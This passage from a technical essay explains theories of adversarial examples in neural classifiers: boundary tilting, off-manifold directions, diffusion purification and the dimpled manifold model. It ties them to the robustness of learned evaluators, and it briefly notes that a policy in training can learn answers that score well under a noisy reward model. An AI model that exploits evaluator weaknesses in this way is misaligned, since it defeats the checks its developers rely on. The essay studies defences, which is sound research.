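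The formula shows that accurate classifiers with badly tilted boundaries exist, but not why training would produce one. Tanay and Griffin blame overfitting. They replaced 5% of the images in the half-noise problem with pure noise and kept the labels. Nothing in these images indicates the label, so no classifier can get more than half of them right on average, and the lowest achievable error is 2.5%.

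They trained a linear support vector machine on this data with and without regularisation. With regularisation, which allowed it to misclassify some training images, its training error was 2.2% and its deviation angle was 0.032 of a right angle. Without regularisation, it had to classify every training image correctly, and it did so by using a combination of pixels that happened to separate the corrupted images by label. This raised the deviation angle to 0.97 of a right angle and reduced an uncorrupted image's L2 distance from the boundary from about 35 to about 1.7, or roughly 0.017 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The adversarial changes became faint and noise-like, similar to those that fool deep networks, although the classifier was still linear.

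Regularisation here penalises large weights. Shrinking the weights and the offset together doesn't move the boundary, so their size matters only through its effect on training, which the 2018 follow-up explains. The loss depends on ‖w‖ · d(x), the length of the weight vector times the signed distance from x to the boundary. If the weights are large, almost all the loss comes from misclassified points, so training tilts the boundary to classify the last few of them correctly. If the weights are small, every point contributes in proportion to its distance, so training maximises the average distance instead, which pushes δ towards zero.

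### Threes and sevens

Tanay and Griffin then trained support vector machines at seven levels of regularisation to distinguish 3s from 7s in MNIST. The deviation angle rose steadily from 0.048 of a right angle at the strongest regularisation to 0.92 at the weakest. Test error was lowest at the fourth level and increased over the three weakest levels, as training error approached zero.

They also split the directions perpendicular to the nearest-centroid weight vector into 27 groups, ordered by how much the data varied along them. At the regularisation level with the lowest test error, the classifier relied on each group roughly in proportion to that variation. With less regularisation, it relied more on directions of low variance, and its weights began to look like random noise. It never relied on directions with no variance, because they cannot help fit any training point.

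The remedy failed when they preprocessed the images in either of two standard ways. Pixel normalisation rescales every pixel to have the same variance, and whitening does the same for every principal component (the directions along which the data vary most, next most, and so on). In both cases they tuned the regularisation for the best performance, and test error fell slightly. The last column below gives the result of the cosine formula for their angles.

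| Classifier | Deviation, in right angles | Average distance to boundary, as share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest regularisation | 0.048 | 99.7% |
| Weakest regularisation | 0.92 | 12.5% |
| Pixel normalisation, tuned | 0.95 | 7.8% |
| Whitening, tuned | 1.00 | close to 0 |

A pixel near the edge of the image is almost always black. Normalisation stretches its rare, slight variations until they are as large as those of a pixel in the middle, so a modest weight on the stretched pixel amounts to a huge weight on the original one. The penalty on large weights doesn't prevent this. After whitening, a change of about 10⁻¹⁸ could alter the classifier's answer. Rounding errors are partly responsible for that extreme figure, though not for the effect of normalisation. They left traces of variance in directions that should have had none, which a minimum-variance threshold would prevent.

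### Three types of adversarial example

Tanay and Griffin classify adversarial examples by comparing a classifier with two reference classifiers. One is the nearest-centroid classifier, which has a deviation angle of zero. The other is the most accurate linear classifier possible, or the least tilted one if several are equally accurate.

- **Type 0** examples affect the nearest-centroid classifier itself. They exist whenever the classes are not mirror images of each other.
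- **Type 1** examples affect classifiers that tilt no further than the most accurate one. Some of this tilt is the price of accuracy.
- **Type 2** examples affect classifiers that tilt further than that. The extra tilt gains nothing, since another linear classifier is at least as accurate and has weaker adversarial examples.

In the MNIST experiment, the strongest regularisation produced type 0 adversarial examples, the next three levels produced type 1, and the three weakest produced type 2. The types differ in cause rather than size. Tanay and Griffin note that there is no limit on how far the most accurate classifier may tilt, so type 1 examples can be very strong on some problems.

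### Regularising deep networks

Their theory covers only linear classifiers. They conjectured that deep networks have type 2 examples, caused by overfitting and some non-linear equivalent of tilting. Their evidence in 2016 was that the changes that fooled their overfitted linear classifiers looked like those that fool deep networks on photographs.

If the conjecture is right, stronger regularisation should help. In the 2018 follow-up, Tanay and Griffin trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST with weight decay of 0.0001 and 0.1. The more strongly regularised network had a lower test error (1.2% against 1.6%), and fooling it took larger changes, which made more sense to a human observer. But they acknowledged that weight decay seemed to help less as models became more non-linear.

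Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) argued in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* that most adversarial examples seen in practice are type 2. Their results for linear models fit this well. Goodfellow and colleagues' classifier of 3s and 7s had misclassified 99% of digits under attack. A version trained with weight decay, using the average 3 minus the average 7 as its starting weights, misclassified 59%, although the error on clean digits rose from 1.6% to 4%. For a four-layer network on CIFAR-10, however, weight decay usually added only 3 to 6 percentage points of accuracy under attack, and 6.8 at most. The network without weight decay did better against attacks larger than 16 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

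This supports the conjecture only weakly, but doesn't refute it. Weight decay in a deep network mostly penalises weights that act on the outputs of earlier layers. The experiments with normalised and whitened digits had already shown that weight decay can fail when the weights don't act directly on pixels.

Batch normalisation may be the equivalent of pixel normalisation inside a deep network. This common training aid rescales the inputs to a network's internal units so that they all have the same variance across a batch of images. In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) compared networks with and without it. On CIFAR-10, batch normalisation raised an eight-layer network's clean accuracy from 87.9% to 88.7% but lowered its accuracy under a weak PGD attack from 52.9% to 35.7%. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs,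 it lowered similar networks' accuracy under attack by between 8.5 and 11 points, measured by whether the right label was among their top five guesses.

They explain the effect by a loss of information about the distances between inputs, and do not mention tilting. But the pattern matches Tanay and Griffin's result with preprocessed digits, where rescaling improved accuracy slightly and made the classifier much easier to fool. The batch normalisation paper also reports that weight decay without batch normalisation removed the link between image size and vulnerability on enlarged MNIST digits, which suggests that the link is not inherent, at least for those images. But the CIFAR-10 network without batch normalisation still lost 35 points under attack, so batch normalisation is not the whole cause.

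### Measuring the boundary by direction

Researchers can test the geometry more directly by measuring how far the boundary is from an image in different directions. If deep networks overfit by tilting, their boundaries should be unusually close along directions in which images hardly vary.

In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) first trained a ten-layer network on artificial data in which only one of 100 directions carried information about the label. They then searched for the nearest boundary point within chosen sets of directions. The median distance was 2.5 along the informative direction and 12.4 within the other 99. The network mostly did not use the noise, although it had ample capacity to do so. However, the dataset contained no mislabelled or ambiguous points, which cause tilting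 in Tanay and Griffin's account.

For real images, they sorted directions by spatial frequency, from smooth shading to pixel-scale texture. Natural images vary much more at low frequencies than at high ones, so a tilted boundary should lie close to the images in high-frequency directions. On MNIST and ImageNet they found the opposite: margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones. On CIFAR-10 the margins were fairly even across frequencies.

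They then swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks. On MNIST and ImageNet, the margins roughly swapped too, so the pattern came from the data rather than the network's design.

The CIFAR-10 result is the most favourable to tilting, but it points to type 1 rather than type 2. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a network on images with the high frequencies removed, it was almost insensitive to those frequencies, and its accuracy on ordinary test images was only about 3 points lower. A network trained on the original images classified just 27% of the filtered ones correctly. The original network's boundary was therefore close to the images along low-variance directions that carried some real information, which slightly improved its accuracy. Tanay and Griffin don't count a tilt as overfitting if it improves accuracy on new images.

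Principal components give a finer test than frequency because they order directions by variance. *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023) measured margins within successive groups of ten components. The average margin fell rapidly after the first few groups, and the boundary was close in roughly the 100th to the 1,000th components. Beyond that, the search often failed to find a boundary point within the permitted pixel range, so the measurements don't show how close the boundary is in the directions of lowest variance. Deep-network boundaries seem closest along directions of intermediate variance, which suggests they tilt less than the most tilted boundaries in the linear experiments.

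The theory also implies that distance to the boundary along low-variance directions should reveal little about test accuracy, because the boundary can tilt along those directions without changing how ordinary data is classified. The same measurements support this. Margins in the first principal components best predicted how well a network generalised, and margins in later components were gradually less predictive. Mouton therefore defines a "constrained margin", the distance to the boundary within the top principal components only.

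A flat boundary is closest to an input in only one direction. Deep networks seem to be vulnerable in more directions. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports that boundaries lie close to natural inputs within large subspaces, across several architectures and datasets, and that networks with more curved boundaries are more vulnerable. A non-linear version of the theory would have to explain this curvature as well as the boundary's angle. The paper leaves the connection with overfitting to future work.

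### Leaning without overfitting

A boundary can also run close to the data for reasons other than overfitting. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues built a dataset whose classes could be separated in two ways. Along one direction, the classes alternated in stripes 10 units apart. Along another, a flat boundary could separate them, but the gap between them was much smaller. When this gap was below about 0.4 units, the network used the stripes. When it exceeded about 1 unit, the network switched abruptly to the flat boundary, losing most of the possible margin. Test accuracy was 100% on both sides of the switch, so overfitting could not be the reason. Slight weight decay made training fail and did not make the network switch at a smaller gap. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that training tends to join all the points of a class into one connected region, by a straight path if possible.

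Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, propose almost the reverse of overfitting, that training stops before the network has fully learned some useful features. In their example of telling birds from insects, wing length varies widely and separates most cases, but a large insect can have longer wings than a hummingbird. The presence of a beak settles the remaining cases, although it contributes little variance. Gradient descent has to take steps small enough for the high-variance feature, so it learns the low-variance one slowly. For logistic regression and two-layer linear networks, they prove bounds on the low-variance feature's training time that grow with the ratio of the two variances. At a ratio of a million to one, that feature would take about a million times longer to learn. The loss is close to zero before then, so training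 appears to be finished.

Tanay and Griffin think training fits the low-variance directions too closely, while Haldar and colleagues think it doesn't fit them closely enough, so the two accounts predict opposite effects from very long training. Haldar and colleagues trained ordinary convolutional networks for up to 1,000 passes through MNIST and 4,000 through CIFAR-10, and robustness kept rising long after accuracy stopped improving. With an optimiser that adapts its steps to each direction, the MNIST network reached about 80% accuracy under PGD with ε at 0.3, compared with the 3.5% that Mądry and colleagues reported for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, the figure was about 60%, higher than the 47% that Haldar and colleagues cite for an adversarially trained network.

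These figures probably overstate the gain. After hundreds of passes at nearly zero loss, a network can be so confident that its loss is almost flat around each image, which would stall PGD as it stalled Biggio and colleagues' first attacks on neural networks. A stronger attack might remove much of the gain. Networks with batch normalisation gained nothing from the extra training, so even if the effect is real, it doesn't extend to many standard designs.

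Haldar and colleagues also propose that adversarial training works because its altered images give the data some variance in every direction, so the network learns the low-variance directions faster. This added variance should also discourage tilting, because a boundary very close to the original images would misclassify many of the altered ones. But measurements by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues complicate this explanation. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training changed the images almost entirely at low frequencies, yet the margins grew most at high frequencies, where the training had added hardly any variance.

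### What regularisation could remove

For linear classifiers, the theory predicts that proper regularisation removes type 2 examples without reducing accuracy, since the extra tilt was useless. Types 0 and 1 remain. Tanay and Griffin attribute them to the limited expressiveness of linear models, because no flat boundary captures what makes a 3 different from a 7. Only a model that can express the true distinction could avoid them. Deep networks may be expressive enough, but they are also much harder to regularise, and Tanay and Griffin wrote that they did not know how to do this effectively, or whether it was possible.

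A learned evaluator could therefore meet the nearby standard in principle, if its errors are of type 2 and developers find the right penalty. The MNIST experiments suggest that such a penalty has to act in the space where we measure the size of a change. For images we can use pixel space, but a reward model that scores text has no equally obvious equivalent. If the evaluator's errors are of type 1, like those involving high-frequency features in CIFAR-10, it will lose some accuracy as it becomes more robust, unless it learns a better way to tell good answers from bad ones.

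## The off-manifold account

Tanay and Griffin's support vector machines never relied on directions in which the training images had no variance, but a neural network can because its initial weights are random. According to the off-manifold account, training constrains a network only where there are data. In the many directions that lead away from the data manifold, the output can vary arbitrarily without affecting the training loss. It often changes steeply, so a small step off the manifold may be enough to change the network's answer.

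In the off-manifold account, adversarial examples come from directions that training doesn't affect, so a network could have them without any overfitting. This differs from boundary tilting, which attributes them to fitting the training data too closely.

### Codimension

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) made the geometric argument in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*. Suppose the data lie on a k-dimensional manifold in a d-dimensional input space. The codimension, d − k, is the number of independent directions that lead off the manifold. To resist every change of L2 size up to ε, a classifier has to correctly classify every point within ε of the manifold. These points form a tube that has d dimensions even when k is small.

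Adversarial training tries to make the network correct within a ball of radius ε around each training point. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that n such balls cover at most a share of roughly

n · (2π/(d − k))^(k/2) · ε^k / V

of the tube, where V is the k-dimensional volume of the manifold. For a fixed number of training points, this share goes to zero as the codimension grows.

A flat square with sides of 20 shows why. With a grid of 225 points, every point of the square is within a distance of 1 of a grid point, whatever the dimension of the surrounding space. If ε is 1 and d is 784, half of the tube's volume is more than 0.999 away from the square. At that distance, the ball around a grid point extends only about 0.04 sideways, so it misses nearly everything that is not directly above the grid point. The 225 balls cover less than 0.5% of the tube, and the bound implies that covering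 all of it would take at least about 50,000 balls, or about 125 per unit of area. For a ten-dimensional manifold in the same space, the bound is nearly 30 billion per unit of volume.

A classifier can still be robust when the codimension is high. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training point. Moving an input at right angles to a flat manifold adds the same amount to its squared distance from every training point on that manifold, so the move matters only if it also leads towards another class. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested this on two parallel planes, 2 units apart. With 450 training points, the nearest-neighbour classifier withstood every attack they tried. An adversarially trained network became easier to fool as they increased the codimension, and even with 6,498 training points it did worse than the nearest-neighbour classifier.

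The nearest-neighbour classifier also did well on MNIST, but the comparison there is less fair because the adversarial examples were made to fool the adversarially trained network it was compared with. The nearest-neighbour classifier kept 78% accuracy on these examples, while the network's accuracy fell to zero. An attack designed for the nearest-neighbour classifier did fool it, although the altered digits began to look like the digits it mistook them for.

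Ordinary training had the same weakness as adversarial training. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks to tell apart two concentric circles, with 1,000 training points on each. As they added coordinates that were always zero, the networks became steadily less robust, although the task had not changed. At codimension 10, 97% of the attacks pointed within 10° of the space perpendicular to the circle, compared with about 41% expected for random directions. At codimension 500 the figure was 93%, but almost every random direction would fall within 10° there. The perpendicular directions include the one that leads straight to the other circle, so these figures don't show that the attacks relied on the empty coordinates alone.

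The codimension argument shows how many directions the data leave unconstrained. It doesn't show that a network will be vulnerable in those directions, since a network whose output didn't depend on them would be equally robust at any codimension.

### Weights that training leaves unchanged

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that, in a simple case, standard training does not produce a network that ignores the empty directions. Their data lie in a flat subspace P with d − ℓ dimensions, so ℓ directions are perpendicular to all the data. The network has m hidden neurons and computes

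N(x) = u₁σ(w₁·x) + … + uₘσ(wₘ·x),

where σ is the ReLU and the sign of N(x) gives the class. The entries of each first-layer weight vector wᵢ start as independent random numbers with variance 1/d. Each output weight uᵢ is either 1/√m or −1/√m at random, and stays fixed during training.

Gradient descent changes wᵢ in proportion to the gradient of the loss. For a training point x with label y, which is 1 or −1, that gradient is

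L′(yN(x)) · y · uᵢ · x

if neuron i is active, meaning that wᵢ·x is positive, and zero otherwise. Here L′ is the slope of the logistic loss. Everything in front of x is a single number, so each update is a multiple of a training point, and any sum of updates lies in P. The part of wᵢ perpendicular to P, written ŵᵢ, therefore keeps its random starting value however long training lasts.

We can now work out how steep the network is in the perpendicular directions. Take a point x₀ in P at which a of the m neurons are active. The perpendicular part of the input gradient is the sum of uᵢŵᵢ over those neurons. Each ŵᵢ amounts to ℓ random numbers with variance 1/d, and each uᵢ² equals 1/m. Every entry of the sum therefore has variance a/(md), and there are ℓ entries, so the length of the perpendicular gradient is about

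√( (a/m) · (ℓ/d) ).

The first factor is the share of active neurons, and the second is the share of perpendicular directions. Training affects which neurons are active at x₀, but only through the parts of the weights inside P. Those parts are independent of the ŵᵢ, so the calculation still holds after training. The theorem guarantees at least 71% of the calculated length with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16).

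Suppose half the neurons are active and the data occupy 32 of 784 dimensions. The perpendicular gradient has a length of about √(0.5 × 752/784), or 0.69. If N(x₀) is 5 and the gradient stays constant, a perpendicular change of length 5/0.69, or about 7.2, brings the output to zero. An output of 5 is a reasonable guess because the logistic loss is nearly flat beyond that point, so training does little to raise the output further. Melamed and colleagues consider inputs whose coordinates have a typical size of 1. Such an input has a length of √784 = 28, so the change is about a quarter of the input's length. With 150,528 coordinates, as in a photograph, the required change is still about 7, but the input's length is 388, so the change is less than 2% of that length.

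A second theorem constructs an adversarial example, which a steep gradient alone doesn't guarantee because neurons switch on and off as the input moves. For an input with a positive output, the perturbation is the sum of the ŵᵢ of all neurons with negative output weights, minus the sum for those with positive output weights. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so each neuron responds mainly to its own term. The perturbation therefore raises the input to neurons with negative output weights and lowers it for those with positive ones. The same direction works for every input of a class, and the reverse direction works for the other class.

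This second proof needs far more perpendicular directions than neurons. In the 784-dimensional example, its condition allows only three hidden neurons. Melamed and colleagues regard this as a limitation of their technique rather than of the phenomenon.

The perturbation depends on the random starting weights, so two networks that start from different weights would have unrelated perturbations. The theorem explains why a single network has off-manifold adversarial examples, but not why adversarial examples transfer between networks.

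### Smaller starting weights and weight decay

If the perpendicular gradient is left over from the starting weights, smaller starting weights should reduce it. Melamed and colleagues prove that reducing the standard deviation of these weights from 1/√d to 1/(d√2) limits the size of the perpendicular gradient to 1/√d. For an output of ordinary size, a perpendicular attack then needs a change about as long as the input.

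L2 regularisation, or weight decay, achieves the same thing gradually. Each training step multiplies ŵᵢ by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ the strength of the penalty, and the data don't counteract this. To give the same guarantee as the smaller starting weights in 784 dimensions, ŵᵢ has to shrink to 2.5% of its starting length, which takes about 37,000 steps with η at 0.1 and λ at 0.001. Weak weight decay or short training would leave much of the problem unsolved.

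Melamed and colleagues also tried smaller starting weights in the first layer of three-layer networks, using MNIST digits reduced to 32 principal components and points on a 28-dimensional sphere. Attacks perpendicular to the data subspace then needed larger changes to the input, as did attacks that could go in any direction. Attacks confined to the subspace were about as easy as before, so this remedy does not address errors on the manifold.

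Other training methods also seem to reduce sensitivity in off-manifold directions. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, examined image classifiers trained with gradient penalties, random noise or adversarial examples. All three methods produced classifiers that were more stable off the manifold than on it, although none singles out off-manifold directions. Srinivas and colleagues argue that this happens because the methods discourage sensitivity in every direction, while the classification loss requires some sensitivity along the manifold and none away from it.

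### Deeper networks and curved data

The first step of the proof also holds in any deeper fully connected network. Each update to a first-layer neuron's weights is still a multiple of the input, so the perpendicular part of those weights stays fixed. But later layers can amplify or suppress the response this part causes, and training changes those layers in ways the theorem doesn't cover.

Laus, Parkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks*, extended the weight-decay remedy to networks of any depth that have no ReLUs. Their networks learn to reconstruct a signal from a smaller number of measurements when all signals lie in an unknown subspace. Gradient descent fits the data quickly, then shrinks the network's response to changes perpendicular to the data over a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηλ). In a wide network, this response becomes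 very small. The bound on the response holds for the worst perpendicular direction as well as for random noise. In simulations, weight decay also made a ReLU network more robust to random noise when the data lay in three subspaces, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

In a convolutional network, by contrast, each filter acts on small patches of an image, and each update to the filter is a sum of such patches. Patches of real photographs probably vary in every direction available to a small filter, so training would change every part of the filter's weights.

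Curved data are a more basic problem. A circle has only one dimension but spans a plane, so training alters the weights in both of the plane's directions. If a low-dimensional manifold curves through the whole input space, training could likewise alter the weights in every direction. Melamed and colleagues say it is an open problem to determine when such data lead to small perpendicular adversarial examples.

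Real images lie roughly in a flat subspace. In MNIST, 153 of the 784 principal components account for 95% of the variance, and in CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 do. The remaining variance is small but not zero, so training has some effect in nearly every direction, and the theorem is at best an approximation for these images.

### Projecting inputs onto the manifold

Developers can also remove the unused directions from the input. If the data lie in a known flat subspace, a classifier can first project each input onto it, which deletes every perpendicular change exactly. If the data lie on a curved manifold, developers need a generative model, which learns to produce realistic images and so approximates the manifold. Melamed and colleagues list several defences of this kind from 2017 and 2018.

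Recent versions use diffusion models, which are networks trained to remove noise from images. The defence, called purification, usually adds random noise to the input, removes it in many small steps, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, use a simple Gaussian model to explain why this could help. If the data follow a normal distribution, moving an image towards more probable images by a step of size h multiplies any perturbation along a direction of variance σ² by

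1 − h/σ².

With h = 0.01, a perturbation along a direction of variance 1 keeps 99% of its length at each step, while one along a direction of variance 0.02 keeps only half. After ten steps, 90% of the first perturbation remains but only 0.1% of the second. Purification therefore suppresses off-manifold changes and largely preserves on-manifold ones.

Liu and Wei found that purification does not restore the original image. On CIFAR-10, the purified image was more than three times as far from the original as the attacked image had been. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) similarly reports that purifiers mostly smooth perturbations and rarely reverse them. The benefit comes from compression, as slightly different inputs end up closer together. Liu and Wei measured how much of a small random perturbation survived, and compared this with robust accuracy under changes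 of up to 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale:

| Diffusion steps | Share of perturbation remaining | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 30% | 8.6% |
| 100 | 23% | 23.7% |
| 150 | 20% | 35.3% |

Two other ways of running the diffusion model followed the same curve. But with too many steps, purification removes so much of the original image that ordinary accuracy falls.

These accuracies are for attacks prepared with the same random noise that the purifier used. When the noise differed between attack and test, robust accuracy at 100 steps seemed to be 71.9% instead of 23.7%. Most of the apparent protection therefore came from randomness, which made the gradients less useful to the attacker. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) had reached a similar conclusion.

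An attacker usually can't know the noise in advance, so the lower figure is too low for a single attempt, but an attacker who can resubmit an input gets another chance each time. Randomness would probably protect a learned evaluator even less, because a policy in training receives many scores and can learn which answers score well on average over the noise.

The purifier is also a learned model and makes errors. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, showed that an attack using accurate gradients through the whole system can steer the purifier into producing images that the classifier gets wrong. They traced much of the earlier optimism to faulty gradient code and to tests that purified each attacked image only once. When they corrected both, robust accuracy fell sharply. Taking a majority vote over several purified copies recovered some of that accuracy, but not against attacks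 limited by visual similarity rather than by how much each pixel changes. A small test in *Keep It Real* (2025) also found worst-case accuracy of only 14.1% on a subset of ImageNet.

Purification provides some real protection, but much less than its first results suggested. This doesn't refute the off-manifold account, because a purifier only approximates the manifold, and an attacker can exploit the places where the approximation is poor. Even a purifier with a perfect approximation would fail against any errors on the manifold itself.

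### Unused directions in an evaluator

If the account is right, developers can remove off-manifold errors near ordinary inputs by making the evaluator insensitive to the unused directions or by discarding those directions before scoring. Unlike removing the type 1 errors of the tilting theory, this should not reduce accuracy, because the unused directions carry no information about the right answer. Both methods are difficult when the manifold is unknown. With a rough estimate, developers may discard directions that carry a little information, which lowers accuracy, or keep unused directions that attackers can exploit. For a reward model, they would need to know which small changes to a text's internal representation no ordinary answer could produce.

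Projection alone cannot meet the everywhere standard, because a projecting evaluator would replace gibberish with some ordinary answer and give the gibberish that answer's score, which could be high. The training data don't determine the correct output for gibberish. Srinivas and colleagues point out that even the ideal classifier is undefined off the manifold, because the probability of such an input is zero under every class. People can decide that gibberish deserves a low score, but developers then have to train the evaluator on gibberish explicitly.

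That is a much larger task than covering a thin tube around the data. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) considers a case in which the images a network assigns to one class extend in 3,060 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, and so fill nearly all of image space.

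## The dimpled manifold model

In the off-manifold account, a network is steep away from the data because training has little effect on it there. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, also place adversarial examples off the data manifold, but they think training brings the decision boundary close to the data. In their model, the boundary first moves to the manifold and clings to it, usually within a few passes through the training data. It then slowly develops shallow dimples that put each training example on its correct side.

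### A sheet in a cube

Suppose every input is a point in a three-dimensional cube, and all the real images lie on a flat horizontal sheet halfway up. Red and blue clusters of images alternate on the sheet like the squares of a chessboard. The obvious way to separate the two colors is with vertical walls through the sheet between the clusters. To get a red image classified as blue, an attacker would then have to move it along the sheet into a blue cluster, which would be a large and visible change.

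When Shamir and colleagues trained a network on such a dataset, the boundary ran almost parallel to the sheet, without walls. It passed just below the red clusters and just above the blue ones. The network labels everything above this surface red and everything below it blue. A red image therefore has an adversarial example a short distance straight down, in a region that contains no real images of either class.

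In their explanation of clinging, the network starts with random weights, so in some region the initial boundary may pass well above the sheet, and the network labels every image there blue. The blue images are already classified correctly and have little effect on training, while every red image pulls the boundary down. Where the boundary starts well below the sheet, the blue images pull it up. Either way, it moves towards the sheet, as long as the region contains both classes. Once it is close, red and blue images pull it in opposite directions at different places, and dimples form.

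A short calculation makes the picture more precise. Let N(x) be the network's output at a point x on the sheet, positive for red and negative for blue, and suppose the output rises at a steady rate g with height. At a height h above x, the output is

N(x) + g·h,

which is zero at h = −N(x)/g. The boundary is therefore an upside-down copy of the network's output on the sheet, with its heights divided by g. A dimple has a depth of |N(x)|/g, and this is also how far an attacker has to move the image up or down to change its label.

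### Small, noisy and costly to prevent

In the model, adversarial changes are tiny because g is large. Shamir and colleagues think networks develop steep slopes off the manifold because these allow shallow dimples, so the boundary only has to bend gently around the training examples.

The changes look like noise because they are at right angles to the direction of the other class. To turn a cat into "guacamole", the attacker doesn't move towards pictures of guacamole, so the picture doesn't start to look like guacamole. A step in a random direction in a space of n dimensions changes each of the n numbers by about 1/√n of the step's length. For a photograph of 150,528 numbers, that is about 1/388 of the length.

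Shamir and colleagues point out in an appendix that part of the noisy look comes from the choice of attack. An attack with an L-infinity limit tends to change every pixel by the same amount, however little the pixel matters. With an L2 limit, the changes are largest where they matter most, and they follow the object's outline, with a halo around it.

The model also offers a reason why robust networks tend to be less accurate. A steep slope makes it easier to move the boundary past fixed images during training, but also to move an image past the fixed boundary during an attack. If developers limit the slope, the boundary has to bend more sharply between neighbouring clusters, so the network is harder to train and makes more mistakes.

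The weak point in this argument is that g doesn't affect how the network classifies real images, which depends only on N(x). A smaller g makes the dimples deeper, but the network still has to compute the same outputs on the sheet. If the sheet is flat and the network is fully connected, height doesn't help compute them. All the images have the same height, so a neuron's weight on height adds the same constant for every image, and the neuron's constant term could do that instead. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* proves a related result for two-layer ReLU networks, that surplus dimensions don't affect accuracy on new data but make an ordinarily trained network easier to attack.

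On a curved sheet, height varies from image to image and helps to locate each one, so it could be useful to a network. Experiments in the first version of the paper suggest that curvature matters. Shamir and colleagues generated points in a 128-dimensional cube, labelled them by whether their coordinates averaged more or less than 0.5, and mapped them into a 3,072-dimensional input space. They trained a network on the mapped points, took one attack step from each test point, and divided the step's length by the length of its component along the manifold. For a random direction, this ratio would be about √(3072/128), or 4.9.

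With a linear map, which keeps the manifold flat, the ratio was 1.0001, so the attack went almost entirely along the manifold. With two kinds of curved map, the ratios were 32.8 and 18.1, so the attacks were within about 2° and 3° of perpendicular to the manifold. On one of the curved manifolds, the closest two examples were more than 25 units apart, while adversarial changes had an average length of about 0.5, so the attacks were not reaching real examples of the other class.

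But the chessboard is flat, and the decision boundary still clings to it. Its labels are much harder to separate than those in the linear experiment, so complicated labelling seems to be enough to produce dimples, even when height carries no information about the label.

### Two versions

In the 2021 version, Shamir and colleagues claimed that natural images lie near a low-dimensional manifold, that decision boundaries pass very close to it, and that the gradient is large and roughly perpendicular to the manifold. They acknowledged that the first claim was common knowledge and that the second amounted to saying that adversarial examples exist, so only the third was a new test of the model.

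The 2022 revision made the two phases of training its central claim. It replaced the 3,072-dimensional artificial data with lines and sheets that can be plotted, and moved the tests of perpendicularity to an appendix. It added a longer discussion of adversarial training and credited earlier geometric work, including papers by Tanay and Griffin and by Khoury and Hadfield-Menell.

Some of the first version's explanations were later removed. One was that all images of a class need changes of similar length because the boundary runs parallel to them. Another was that people resist adversarial examples because human vision learns the manifold of natural images and projects every input onto it.

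Neither version explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Shamir and colleagues call this the main remaining mystery and hope that the shared shape of the manifold will help solve it. But a shared manifold may not be enough, because it only determines which directions are perpendicular to the data. There can be thousands of these, and the outputs of two networks could change steeply along entirely different ones.

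### The boundary during training

Shamir and colleagues saw both phases in low-dimensional experiments. They trained two-layer networks on data lying on a line in a plane and on a sheet in a cube, and plotted the decision boundary during training. The boundary approached the data within the first few epochs (passes through the training set), then gradually bent to fit the labels.

For real images, they could only measure distances. In the first version of the paper, they merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two and trained a network to tell them apart. After each epoch, they measured the average distance from 100 random images to the boundary. This distance fell during the first few epochs and then stayed roughly level. In the revised paper, they tracked the same distance for a ResNet50, a standard 50-layer image network.

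A level average is weak evidence of dimpling. The model predicts it, since shallow dimples would hardly change the average, but we would also see it if no dimples formed. The fall in distance is more informative, but in high dimensions the boundary is already close to the images before training. The distance in the theorems about random networks, ‖x‖/√d up to a constant factor, is around 0.5 for a CIFAR-10 image with typical pixel values of 0.5. The trained CIFAR-10 network in the paper's attack experiments had an average distance of 0.3. Clinging can therefore explain why the boundary stays near the data, but it probably doesn't explain how the boundary got there.

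The level curve also seems to conflict with Haldar and colleagues, who found that robustness kept rising over hundreds of epochs of ordinary training. In their low-dimensional example, the network classified all training and test points correctly from 100 epochs onwards, yet the boundary kept moving away from the data. The dimpled manifold model could fit this result if dimples keep deepening as the network becomes more confident, since their depth is |N(x)|/g. For real images, the conflict may arise partly because Haldar and colleagues used weak PGD attacks.

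### Attacks along the manifold and away from it

Nobody knows the exact manifold of natural images, so Shamir and colleagues approximated it with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs it. They nudged each number in an image's code, recorded how the reconstruction changed, and treated the directions of these changes as the manifold's directions near that image. The codes had 16 numbers for MNIST, 128 for CIFAR-10 and 3,584 for ImageNet. They used only two classes from CIFAR-10 (planes and cars) and two from ImageNet (goldfish and white sharks).

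They then ran three versions of PGD, one without restrictions, one with every step confined to the manifold's directions, and one with every step perpendicular to them. The table gives the average L2 distance to an adversarial example for each. The last column shows how many times farther an on-manifold attack would have to go than an unrestricted one if the network were locally linear and its gradient pointed in a random direction. This is √(n/k), where n is the number of input dimensions and k is the length of the code.

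| Dataset | Unrestricted | Off-manifold | On-manifold | On-manifold ÷ unrestricted | Same ratio for a random gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.01 | 1.05 | 3.68 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
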